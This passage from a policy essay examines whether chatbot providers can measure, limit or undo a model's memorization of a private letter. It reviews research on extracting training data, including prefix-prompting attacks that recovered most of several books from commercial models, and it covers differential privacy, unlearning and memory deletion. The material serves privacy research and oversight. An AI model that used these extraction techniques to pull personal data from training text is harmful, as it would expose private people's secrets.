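People also need information to refuse. Someone who has never heard of memorization has no particular reason to turn training off. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, Daniel Susser argues that privacy disclosures are valuable even if consent frameworks are not. The notice about the letter would therefore keep much of its purpose, since the woman could use it to judge when refusing was worth the trouble, and journalists and regulators could hold the provider to it.

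Replacing consent does not remove the problem of opacity either. A regulator deciding whether a risk is unreasonable needs some idea of how large it is, and so does a provider that has promised to put its users' interests first. If nobody can estimate how often a model will repeat a letter like this one, the regulator and the provider will be guessing much as the woman was.

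## What a provider can find out about what its model has memorized

The notice about the woman's letter left a blank, N, for the number of training passages per million tested that the company had recovered from its last model. A provider can't look up the sister's name in the weights, but it has the training data, the finished model and plenty of computing power, so it can learn a good deal about what the model has memorized.

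### Scoring one passage

The usual test for memorization starts with a passage that the tester knows was in the training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The tester splits the passage into a prefix and a suffix, typically of 50 tokens (about 37 words) each, and gives the model the prefix to continue. If the continuation matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted. With the letter, a tester might supply the greeting and the first sentences and see whether the model goes on to name the illness.

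In this version the software always picks the most probable next token, so the answer is a plain yes or no. Chatbots usually choose among several likely tokens at random, which makes the probability of the suffix a better measure. It is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each calculated from everything that comes before it:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁, …, t₄₉)

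Multiplying 50 token probabilities magnifies small differences in them. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 99 percent, it produces the whole suffix about 60 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token, it produces the suffix about once in 200 attempts, and at 50 percent, it does so less than once in a quadrillion.

The tester can calculate the chance that a model will produce the exact suffix without generating any text, by running the passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early version of Meta's Llama had a 14 percent chance of producing the exact suffix, but the yes-or-no test recorded a failure because a slightly different wording was marginally more probable. Adding the chances of two near-identical versions brought the total to 36 percent.

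Near copies matter for privacy, since a letter with one adjective changed still reveals the diagnosis. They are hard to count because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a suffix of 50. Cooper and colleagues devised a search that finds the most likely ones with little computation. For OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, including near copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. Some passages in their experiments had no chance of being reproduced exactly but a more than 85 percent chance of being reproduced almost word for word.

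Outsiders often cannot run such tests on commercial systems. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 does not give users token probabilities, and Google's interface for Gemini gives them only for the top 20 tokens. The companies themselves have full access, and developers already include results of the yes-or-no test in reports on new models. Because scoring takes a single pass, a provider could in principle score every conversation it had trained on, using less computing than the training took. The woman would have to decide before the model was trained and could be tested, but the provider would have the results in time to hold the model back.

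### Why a model would keep a single letter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, offers an explanation of why a system meant to learn general patterns would memorize something it saw once. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning that a large share of cases belong to types that are individually rare.

Suppose a system learns to classify cases from a million examples, and there are 200,000 rare kinds of case, each making up one case in a million. About 37 percent of these kinds will appear exactly once in the training data, and together they will account for about 7 percent of future cases. If training discarded every one-off example as a fluke, the system would have no examples to use for that 7 percent. Some one-off examples are flukes, but the system can't separate them from the useful ones, so the most accurate policy is to memorize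 them all.

Feldman's theory is about the labels a classifier attaches to examples, so it doesn't show that a language model needs to memorize anyone's exact words. A model might benefit from learning that an illness has an unusual early symptom without needing the name of a patient who had it. But the theory does give a reason to doubt that memorization of rare examples is just a defect that better training will remove.

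In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, 2025). The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026). In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text at up to 150 times the rate that typical user queries produce. A chatbot could therefore reveal little memorized text in ordinary use even though its weights held a good deal of it. Providers have long since replaced the models in both studies, and the studies are better evidence that extraction is possible than of how often it happens.

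### Telling memorized text from predictable text

A model can also produce a passage that was not in its training data. Many letters contain the words "I was so sorry to hear about your diagnosis", and a capable model will complete that sentence whether or not it was trained on this woman's letter. A tester who counts every match as memorization will overestimate how much the model has memorized.

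Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, propose to solve this with a matched comparison. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, which OLMo 2 32B had trained on, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. The model could not have memorized the second group, so its success on those passages measures how predictable such text is. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens.

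With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages, while the false-positive rate, based on the newer passages, was 1.84 percent. The second figure is 24 percent of the first, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. Longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent came from a single newer passage that turned out to overlap with the training data.

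The same comparison can set a threshold for the probability score. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms and counts a passage as memorized only if it scores higher than all but that share of the controls. With 5,000 controls, the lowest false-alarm rate the tester can certify is one in 5,001. This guarantee depends on how closely the two groups match. A passage that scores below the threshold may still be in the weights in a form that this prompt and this score don't detect, so Cooper and colleagues insist that a failed test is not evidence against memorization.

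A provider could apply this design to conversations by setting aside a random share of those it was allowed to train on, training on the rest, and comparing the scores for the two groups. Unlike a result for Wikipedia, this would give the provider a defensible value of N for material like the woman's letter.

Without such controls, even specialists disagree about what a result means. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of copyrighted books, reports that after extra training, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the study counts any run of five matching words, so a phrase such as "two cups on the table" would qualify. The study also pools matches from generated text about 100 times as long as the book, and its prompts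 include plot summaries that may reveal some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest recovered passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, but says that the study reports too little to show how inflated the 85 to 90 percent figure is.

### What came out of commercial models

The strongest public evidence about commercial chatbots also concerns books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover thirteen books from four systems (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They measured the share of each book they recovered, counting only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly and in the right order.

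For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8 percent of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also yielded more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less, but even the 4 percent of *Harry Potter* from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. The longest passage, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words, whereas the longest string Nasr and colleagues had recovered from ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered nothing.

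The experiments used different settings for each system, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. GPT-4.1's low figure is especially easy to misread because the system refused to continue after the first chapter. That refusal reflects the system's safeguards and doesn't show whether the later chapters are in its weights. Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, points out that a model memorizes during training, and that whether it then regurgitates depends on the design of the whole system around it. A provider can therefore reduce how much memorized text users see without changing what the model has memorized.

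In September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies what they had found, and three acknowledged the message. The companies may already have known from their own tests. If not, university researchers without access to the weights had discovered something the companies were far better placed to find.

Public tests of what models released in 2026 have memorized in their weights are hard to find, so outsiders who judge a current chatbot mostly have to extrapolate from tests of older models. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) examines Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in 2026, but it tests whether they leak information from their prompts, such as social security numbers. Its results are relevant to a chatbot's memory feature, which puts stored notes about a user into the prompt, rather than to the weights.

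### Copying when nobody asks for it

Ahmed and colleagues were trying to extract the text of the books. A stranger who might see the sister's diagnosis would more likely be asking an ordinary question, so how often the model regurgitates memorized text in ordinary use matters more to the sister than how often someone can extract it on purpose.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured both for three models with public training data: Comma, DFM Decoder (a Danish model built on Comma), and OLMo 3 32B. They generated 200,000 texts from various kinds of prompt and searched the training data for each one. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. Each range covers four combinations of model and dataset.

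| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences led to much less copying than prompts taken from the training data. Surprisingly, OLMo 3 still reached 41.4 percent, as the last row shows. Most of the text that the models copied without a prompt was boilerplate, such as software licences, code and web page templates. The researchers inspected 100 copied outputs from OLMo 3, and 72 were code or coding exercises. The models sometimes continued ordinary sentences with Bible passages.

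Some of the copied text appeared only once in the training data. Barmina and colleagues found at least one such passage in 6.6 percent of Comma's unprompted outputs. A passage can be unique word for word and still follow a template that appears thousands of times, which makes this finding less alarming. But a provider still can't assume that its model will repeat only text that appears often in its training data.

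Unlike chatbots, the three models have not been trained in how to answer users. Such training could raise or lower the rates, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their results to models that have had it. Their prompts are also not a sample of what real people type.

A company that keeps its training data could adapt the method of Barmina and colleagues and search that data for long matches with a sample of its chatbot's actual answers. Building the search index for OLMo 3's data took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time, which is a lot for a university but little for a large AI company. The search would also find copying that targeted tests miss. When the researchers gave a model the start of a training document, it produced the document's true continuation only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of the time, so most of the long copied passages came from other documents.

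### Copies, timing and size

To warn people before training, a provider needs to know what makes memorization likely. Observing finished models doesn't settle this, because a sentence that appears often in the training data may also be simple, and either could explain why a model repeats it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment. They trained models of one billion and eight billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions at random. They inserted some texts once and others 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and left out a control group.

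The models memorized more of a text when the training data contained more copies of it. The larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset, so adding other text can reduce memorization of a sensitive passage. The final model had not memorized texts that the researchers inserted only during the first quarter of training. It memorized more when they inserted the texts only during the last quarter than when they spread the same texts over the whole run.

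These results agree with earlier studies that Xiong and colleagues review. Models seldom memorize examples with few duplicates, and a model trained on data with many duplicates produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. Commercial models are much larger than the Hubble models, which increases the risk of memorization, but they also train on far more text, which reduces it.

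How many times a text must appear in the training data before a model memorizes it depends on how memorization is measured. The larger Hubble model gave Wikipedia passages that appeared four times a noticeably higher probability than passages absent from its training data, but exact repetition became detectable only at 16 copies. A single copy of some test questions was enough to raise the model's score on them, so one exposure can affect a model without enabling it to recite the text.

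A provider can find out most of these facts about the letter before training starts. It can search for other copies, and it knows the size of the model and when in training it will use the conversation. There may be more copies than the woman thinks. If the provider turns each of the chatbot's replies into a separate training example, a conversation in which she asks for five revisions could put the letter in the training data five times. The sister may also have sent the letter to other relatives, who pasted it into the same chatbot.

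Timing might also make the letter more likely to be memorized. Companies often train a general model first and then adjust it with a smaller set of conversations, which would put the letter near the end of training, where the Hubble models memorized most. The kind of training also matters. Xiong and colleagues report that in one study of code, data memorized during fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) mostly stayed memorized through the later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers. The study found minimal evidence that models memorized data introduced during reinforcement learning itself.

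### Names, birthdays and addresses

A short fact poses more danger to the sister than a 37-word quotation does. Her name and the name of her illness might take up ten tokens, and the Wikipedia test produced many false positives at that length.

The Hubble biographies show that people can extract more from a model when they already know more about the person they are asking about. Each biography listed facts such as a name, nationality, birthday and email address. When a prompt supplied most of the biography, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset filled in the missing fact with almost 100 percent accuracy, even with only 16 copies of the biography in its training data. It did much worse when given just the name. A neighbour who knows the sister's town, job and children is therefore a greater threat to her privacy than a stranger.

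Wei and colleagues also inserted chats between invented characters. The models did little better than chance when given a username and asked to pick the character's description from ten candidates. When given a description and asked to pick the username, they were right 34 percent of the time for chats that appeared 64 times, compared with 10 percent by chance. Anyone who had tried only the first question would have concluded that the models had memorized nothing from the chats.

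In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (October 2026), Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including athletes, politicians and federal judges. The model gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58 percent of cases, and a consistent home address in 54 percent.

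A model's answers can be consistent without being correct. It can repeat the same invented address many times, and the reported figures don't establish that judges live at the addresses it gave. Famous people's birthdays also appear on many web pages. The study is good evidence that a model can connect a name with a widely published fact, but weaker evidence that it discloses secrets.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts an email address or phone number in a model's output as a leak only if it matches one of 86,689 addresses or 27,262 phone numbers in the Enron emails, a collection of about half a million messages from the failed energy company that was part of the models' training data. A provider could apply the same standard to its own records, but a journalist who got a plausible address from a chatbot would have to verify it some other way. An invented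 address isn't evidence of memorization, though it can still harm the person it belongs to.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the provider has trained on the letter and wants to know whether the model will reveal the diagnosis. Its staff write 10,000 relevant prompts, such as questions about living with this illness in the sister's town, and the letter appears in none of the model's responses.

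Now suppose that each relevant prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the passage. If p is that chance and n is the number of independent attempts, the probability of seeing the passage at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model reveals a memorized passage on average once in a billion relevant prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 0.001 percent chance of detecting it. The chance that the passage appears at least once rises to 63 percent over a billion prompts and 95 percent over three billion. If users typed a million relevant prompts a day, they would reach a billion in less than three years. The passage could then appear without anyone trying to extract it, even though the provider had honestly reported a clean test.

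After the clean test of 10,000 prompts, the provider can be fairly confident that the chance per prompt is below about 3 in 10,000, at least for prompts like the ones it tried. If the chance were higher, a run of 10,000 failures would have had a probability of less than 5 percent. But 3 in 10,000 is still 300,000 times as high as one in a billion.

Direct scoring does much better. Because the provider has the letter, it can calculate the probability of the passage after any prompt it chooses, and can easily detect a chance of one in a billion. But it doesn't know which prompts people will type over the coming years. It also has to decide which altered versions of the passage would still count as a leak, and it cannot count them all.

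Some memorized text, however, is too unlikely to be output to matter. In a second experiment, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with newer books by the same authors. Judged by that comparison, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7 percent if near copies count. The least likely memorized passages had probabilities of around one in 10²¹ or lower. At a thousand attempts a second, producing such a passage would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

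For this reason, Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractable only if a realistic number of attempts would produce it. A limit of 100,000 attempts is reasonable for one determined person but too low for a popular chatbot. Its users together make far more attempts than any attacker, even though few of them would be relevant to one letter. A passage with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each attempt would be safe from the one person, but quite possibly not from all the chatbot's users combined.

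A provider cannot treat a clean test result as permanent. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reviews evidence that further training can change what people can extract from a model, and that information may remain recoverable after a model stops producing it directly. A provider would therefore have to repeat its tests after each update. Filters that look for exact copies don't remove the uncertainty. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* describes research in which memorized information still leaked in slightly altered form.

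One long, distinctive match is therefore enough to show that a model has memorized a passage, but no number of failed attempts can show that it hasn't. Even so, a provider can often show that the risk under the conditions it has tested is below a certain size.

### Famous text and a single message

Most of the dramatic results concern text that exists in many copies, such as *Harry Potter*, which is widely quoted and pirated online. Results vary a lot even among books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) examined 200 books in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* and found that some models had memorized a few of them in full. They point out that the average memorization rate over random training text is a poor guide to how much of any particular work a model has memorized.

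Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining regurgitation* that parties in court are disputing a regurgitation rate of 0.00012 percent. If that were the share of answers containing training text, a billion answers would include 1,200 that did. The woman could not learn from this figure whether her letter was among them, or whether the 1,200 were private letters or software licences.

There is strong, direct evidence that commercial models have memorized long stretches of some famous books, because people have recovered them. The evidence about a single private message is indirect. The work on duplicates suggests that a model will rarely repeat a message word for word if it appeared once among trillions of tokens. The Hubble models and the early extraction studies give reasons to think this could still happen, especially if the message appeared several times or late in training. None of the studies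 described here tested a commercial model's weights on private conversations that its provider had used for training. Only providers could easily run such a test, and if they haven't, their users face what Müller calls shallow opacity.

For the woman's letter, the limits of what a provider can find out are roughly these:

- It can know whether it trained on the letter, how many exact copies the training data contained, and when in training it used them. Once the model exists, it can also know the probability that a given prompt will produce a given passage, and whether the answers it has checked contain long copies of training text.
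- It can estimate how often the model memorizes conversations of this kind, using a matched comparison with conversations it held back. It can make a rougher estimate before training, from the number of copies, the size of the model and tests of earlier models. It can also estimate how often ordinary use leads to copying, if it samples real answers.
- It cannot rule out that some prompt nobody has tried will bring out the diagnosis, that the model will reveal it in altered words or as a short fact, or that further training or a new method will make it easier to recover.

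## Whether retention can be limited in advance or undone afterwards

Testing leaves the woman with a risk that the provider can estimate but not rule out. She could accept it more easily if the provider guaranteed beforehand that no single letter would change the model much, or if she could take the letter back later. Computer scientists have a method for giving that guarantee, and European law gives people a right to withdraw consent, but both are weaker in practice than they sound.

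### A mathematical limit on one record

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. Imagine that a provider trains a model on a dataset that includes a particular record, and then trains again on the same data without it. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[result in S, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S, without the record] + δ

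and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Epsilon (ε) controls how far the two probabilities can differ, and delta (δ) is a tiny extra allowance. Smaller values give stronger protection.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the provider trained on the letter, which means odds of 1 to 99. If we ignore delta, nothing he learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε. With an epsilon of 1, they rise to at most 2.72 to 99, or about 2.7 percent. With an epsilon of 2, his estimate can rise to at most about 7 percent. With an epsilon of 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, and his estimate could rise above 99 percent. A company that advertises differential privacy without stating its epsilon has therefore promised very little.

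The limit holds whatever else the observer knows and whatever method he uses, including methods not yet invented. It therefore partly answers Müller, whose argument depends on our inability to foresee such methods. It also covers the billions of prompts that no tester can try. Suppose a model that never trained on the letter would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain identifying sentence by coincidence somewhere in its next billion answers. With an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, training on the letter could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. The provider could print this figure in the notice before training began.

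The guarantee covers only what her record adds, so a model could still infer things about the sister's health from patterns in other people's conversations.

### How noisy training works

In ordinary training, the software works out a gradient for each example, a list of small changes to the weights that would help the model predict that example. The usual private method, DP-SGD, limits and blurs these changes:

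1. The software draws a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that even a very unusual example can have only a limited effect.
3. It adds the gradients together, then adds random noise in proportion to that fixed length.
4. It adjusts the weights by the noisy average and repeats the process with a new batch, while keeping a running total of the privacy lost.

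Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model released in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 rounds, each using about 518,000 texts. In any one direction, the noise was typically about 61 percent of the most that a single text could contribute. Noise of that size can hide one text's contribution but barely disturbs a pattern that thousands of texts share. Private training therefore needs very large batches and a lot of computing power to process them.

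### What VaultGemma guarantees and what it costs

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, from scratch with differential privacy on the dataset it had used for Gemma 2, about 13 trillion tokens. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion. The team prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

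This protection reduced the model's performance. VaultGemma answered 11 percent of the questions correctly on a trivia test, while a non-private Gemma model of the same size answered 40 percent correctly. In *VaultGemma*, their announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judged it about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

Private training also seems to make models less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original data, then had it write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, an automatic checker judged 37.7 percent of its claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8 percent after private training with an epsilon of 16, and 31.6 percent with an epsilon of 8. The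 original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9 percent, so the stricter privacy setting may have taught it nothing about them. VaultGemma was also less accurate than non-private models in the same family. The private models produced false claims in place of facts they had failed to learn, so a model that never learned the sister's diagnosis could still generate a false one.

When it came out, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained privately from the start, and no larger one seems to have followed. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but it mentions only VaultGemma as having been trained privately from the start. Commercial chatbots are far larger, and few customers would accept one that performed like a model from 2020.

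A provider could compromise by training a model in the ordinary way on other text, then using private training only for users' conversations. The VaultGemma team warns that this leaves the original training data exposed and can create a false sense of security. The compromise would still protect the woman's letter, as long as the letter was used only in the private stage.

### Whose secret counts as one record

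VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each training sequence, so it can be weaker for a person whose information appears in several. Google's sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record. Epsilon grows in proportion to the number of records, so five copies at an epsilon of 2 have a combined epsilon of 10. If five revisions of the woman's reply put the letter into five training sequences, the limit on an observer's belief rises from 7 percent to more than 99 percent.

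Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested the second case with 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for a non-private Gemma model with two billion parameters. Some of the passages were strings of random-looking characters that are nearly impossible to guess. These results are consistent with Google's guarantee and its clean test, since passages picked at random mostly occur only once.

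Protection for each user would be better because it covers everything one account contributes, including all five revisions. To provide it, the company must know which data belongs to which user. Ted considers this fundamentally impossible for text gathered from across the web, but a chatbot company's conversations are linked to account names.

The sister has no account. If she tells four relatives about her diagnosis and each of them pastes the news into the chatbot, it is in four users' data, and per-user protection treats it as four people's information. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) discusses a stricter version for chats and emails, which links each item to everyone associated with it. To use it, the provider would have to identify who appears in every conversation. It would also have to decide what counts as a secret, and *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose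 LLMs* (2026) points out that language has no universal unit of sensitive information. Mathematically, a secret that forty people discuss is no different from a fact that forty people happen to know.

### What withdrawal means in law

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Before she agrees, the company has to tell her that she can withdraw. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. After she withdraws, Article 17 entitles her to have the data erased if the company has no other legal basis for keeping it.

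Suppose the woman, with her sister's agreement, consents in March, the provider trains a model on the letter in April, and she withdraws her consent in May. The April training remains lawful. The provider must stop using her conversation for new models and, unless it has some other ground for keeping it, delete it from its logs and training files. Article 7(3) does not mention trained models. Any right she has over the model's weights depends on whether they still contain personal data, which regulators and companies dispute.

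### Retraining, unlearning and output filters

The surest way to remove the letter from the weights is to delete it from the training data and train the model again. For a large model this is extremely expensive, and no provider would do it for one letter. A provider could instead collect withdrawal requests, leave those conversations out of the training data for its next model, and shut down the old model by an announced date. The woman could then have the letter removed, though she would have to wait for the old model to be shut down.

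Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result without retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word too loosely. They would reserve it for methods whose result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. One common way to define "nearly" is to apply the differential privacy inequality to the unlearned and retrained models. A model trained with a small epsilon therefore comes close to meeting the definition for any single record before anyone asks for a deletion, so a strong limit on retention in advance reduces the need to undo it afterwards.

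Most unlearning methods for language models have a less ambitious goal. A typical method runs training in reverse on the text to be removed, which makes each correct next word less probable, and continues ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. Other methods scramble the model's internal signals when the topic comes up, or train it to answer "I don't know".

An output filter blocks certain answers before users see them. It works immediately and may be enough against a stranger asking ordinary questions. But the letter's influence stays in the model's weights, so the filter offers no protection if somebody steals or publishes them. The provider also needs a record of what to block, which may mean keeping the sister's name to suppress it.

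### Whether unlearned data comes back

Researchers test unlearning by trying to reverse it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to a model with six billion parameters. One method lowered the model's accuracy on the deleted text from 79 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the settings. One more round of training on that text brought accuracy back to about 77 percent.

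That is a severe test, because somebody who already has the letter doesn't need to recover it from a model. Xu and colleagues found that training on other material also brought deleted information back, though more slowly. When they simulated up to 100 deletion requests in a row, some methods damaged the whole model. Permanent removal without such damage was rare, and they single out one apparent case.

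Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the woman's in *PrivUn*, testing 19 unlearning methods on personal details from the Enron emails. They tried to recover the details by asking for them directly, by adding a few examples to the prompt, and by training the model further. Most methods changed mainly the last layers of the network and left the information in the middle ones. Even after Chen and colleagues improved the methods, further training recovered about 30 percent of the details. Making the model forget one person's details also did not make it forget those of people they had written to. A provider that unlearned the woman's conversations therefore could not count on removing what the model had learned about her sister from other sources.

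Unlearned content can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Companies often compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes them cheaper to run. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that compression to four bits per weight brought back up to 83 percent of unlearned content. In *DurableUn* (2026), Khan and Sohel tested seven unlearning methods and found the same effect in models that had passed a deletion check before compression. Compression to eight bits did not bring the content back.

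Newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method whose effect largely survives four-bit compression. After compression, the model's score for repeating deleted text hardly changed on a set of books, but rose from about 1 to 6 on a scale of 100 on news articles. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) looked for traces of deleted data inside a Llama model and found about five times as much after a reverse-training method as after RMU, a method that scrambles internal signals. Unlearning therefore shows some promise, but the evidence comes from small models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments use models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

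A person who withdraws consent also wants to know that the provider has done what she asked. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) judged eleven deletion methods by whether the model stops producing the deleted data, whether it keeps its other abilities, whether outsiders are unable to detect that anything is missing, and whether the provider gets evidence of the deletion. None met all four criteria. The last two conflict, because a clear sign that the sister's details are gone can also reveal to a stranger that they were once there.

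Tiwary and colleagues offer a remedy that scores much better. The original model drafts each answer, and software compares how probable the draft is under the original and the unlearned model. If the gap is large, the software rejects the draft and has the original model try again. This may protect the sister well in ordinary use, but the model trained on her diagnosis is still running, and the arrangement is a filter in Yoon and colleagues' terms. The evidence of deletion is also a number the provider calculates from two models only it can see, so the woman would still have to trust the provider or an outside auditor.

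### Deleting what a chatbot remembers

Deletion ought to be easier in a chatbot's memory feature, which stores text. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested this in *FORGETMENOT*. In June and July 2026, they invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, including illnesses, debts and family conflicts, and had them chat with five commercial products. They then deleted everything and asked about each attribute directly. After ordinary conversations, ChatGPT still disclosed the right answer in 26.7 percent of responses, Copilot in 23.8 percent and Replika in 13.4 percent. Claude did so in 0.6 percent and Gemini in none, although both leaked more when the earlier conversations had contained phrases such as "remember this".

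A chatbot could guess some of the attributes, such as whether a person drinks alcohol. But ChatGPT disclosed ulcerative colitis and the approval of a particular work visa, which it would be less likely to guess. The percentages are rough because they come from only two invented people, but the differences between products suggest that much better deletion is possible. Users also could not easily check what a chatbot had retained, since direct questions before deletion revealed about 21 percent more of the attributes than the memory pages showed.

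Facts survive deletion partly because later messages repeat them. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, describes a user who says he lives in Paris and later deletes that message and the reply to it. Someone could still work out where he lives from the chatbot's other answers. If the woman deleted only the message containing her sister's letter, the draft replies would remain, with their sympathetic references to the treatment.

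Ohrimenko's system records which earlier messages the chatbot was given when it wrote each answer. Deleting a message then deletes every answer that drew on it, directly or through other answers. To avoid deleting whole conversations, the system gives the chatbot only the most relevant earlier messages. Nothing comparable exists for weights, where every training example may have influenced everything the model learned after it.

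### The order to keep deleted chats

A provider that is technically able to delete data may still be legally barred from doing so. In May 2025, in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The publishers wanted the logs because they might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

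The order covered free and paid consumer accounts but not enterprise customers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved under the order. Someone who deleted a chat that summer because it contained a diagnosis had done everything the product allowed, yet OpenAI kept a copy for a lawsuit that had nothing to do with her. Courts have good reasons to stop parties from destroying evidence, so a provider should promise to delete data unless a court orders it not to, and should tell users when that happens.

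### Consent that nobody can fully take back

Consent to an irreversible act can still be valid, as the antibody trial suggested. A kidney donor can change her mind until the operation begins but can't have the kidney back a year later, and nobody concludes that her consent was invalid. Likewise, a volunteer can leave a study, but the investigators can't remove her results from a published article or from copies that other scientists have downloaded. In American drug trials, the Food and Drug Administration expects investigators to keep the data they collected before a volunteer left. In each case, withdrawal affects only what happens afterwards, much as it does under Article 7(3), and the person can learn this before she agrees.

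But these comparisons support the provider less than they seem to. The surgeon's act is over when the donor wakes up, whereas the provider goes on running the model, and each new prompt is another chance for it to reproduce the letter. An objection made today is therefore partly an objection to what the provider will do later. Drug trials keep data collected before people withdraw because, if everyone who felt ill took their results with them, the drug would look safer than it is. The provider has no such reason, since removing one family's letter would not distort a chatbot. It keeps using the old model because replacing it is expensive, which justifies some delay but not running the model indefinitely.

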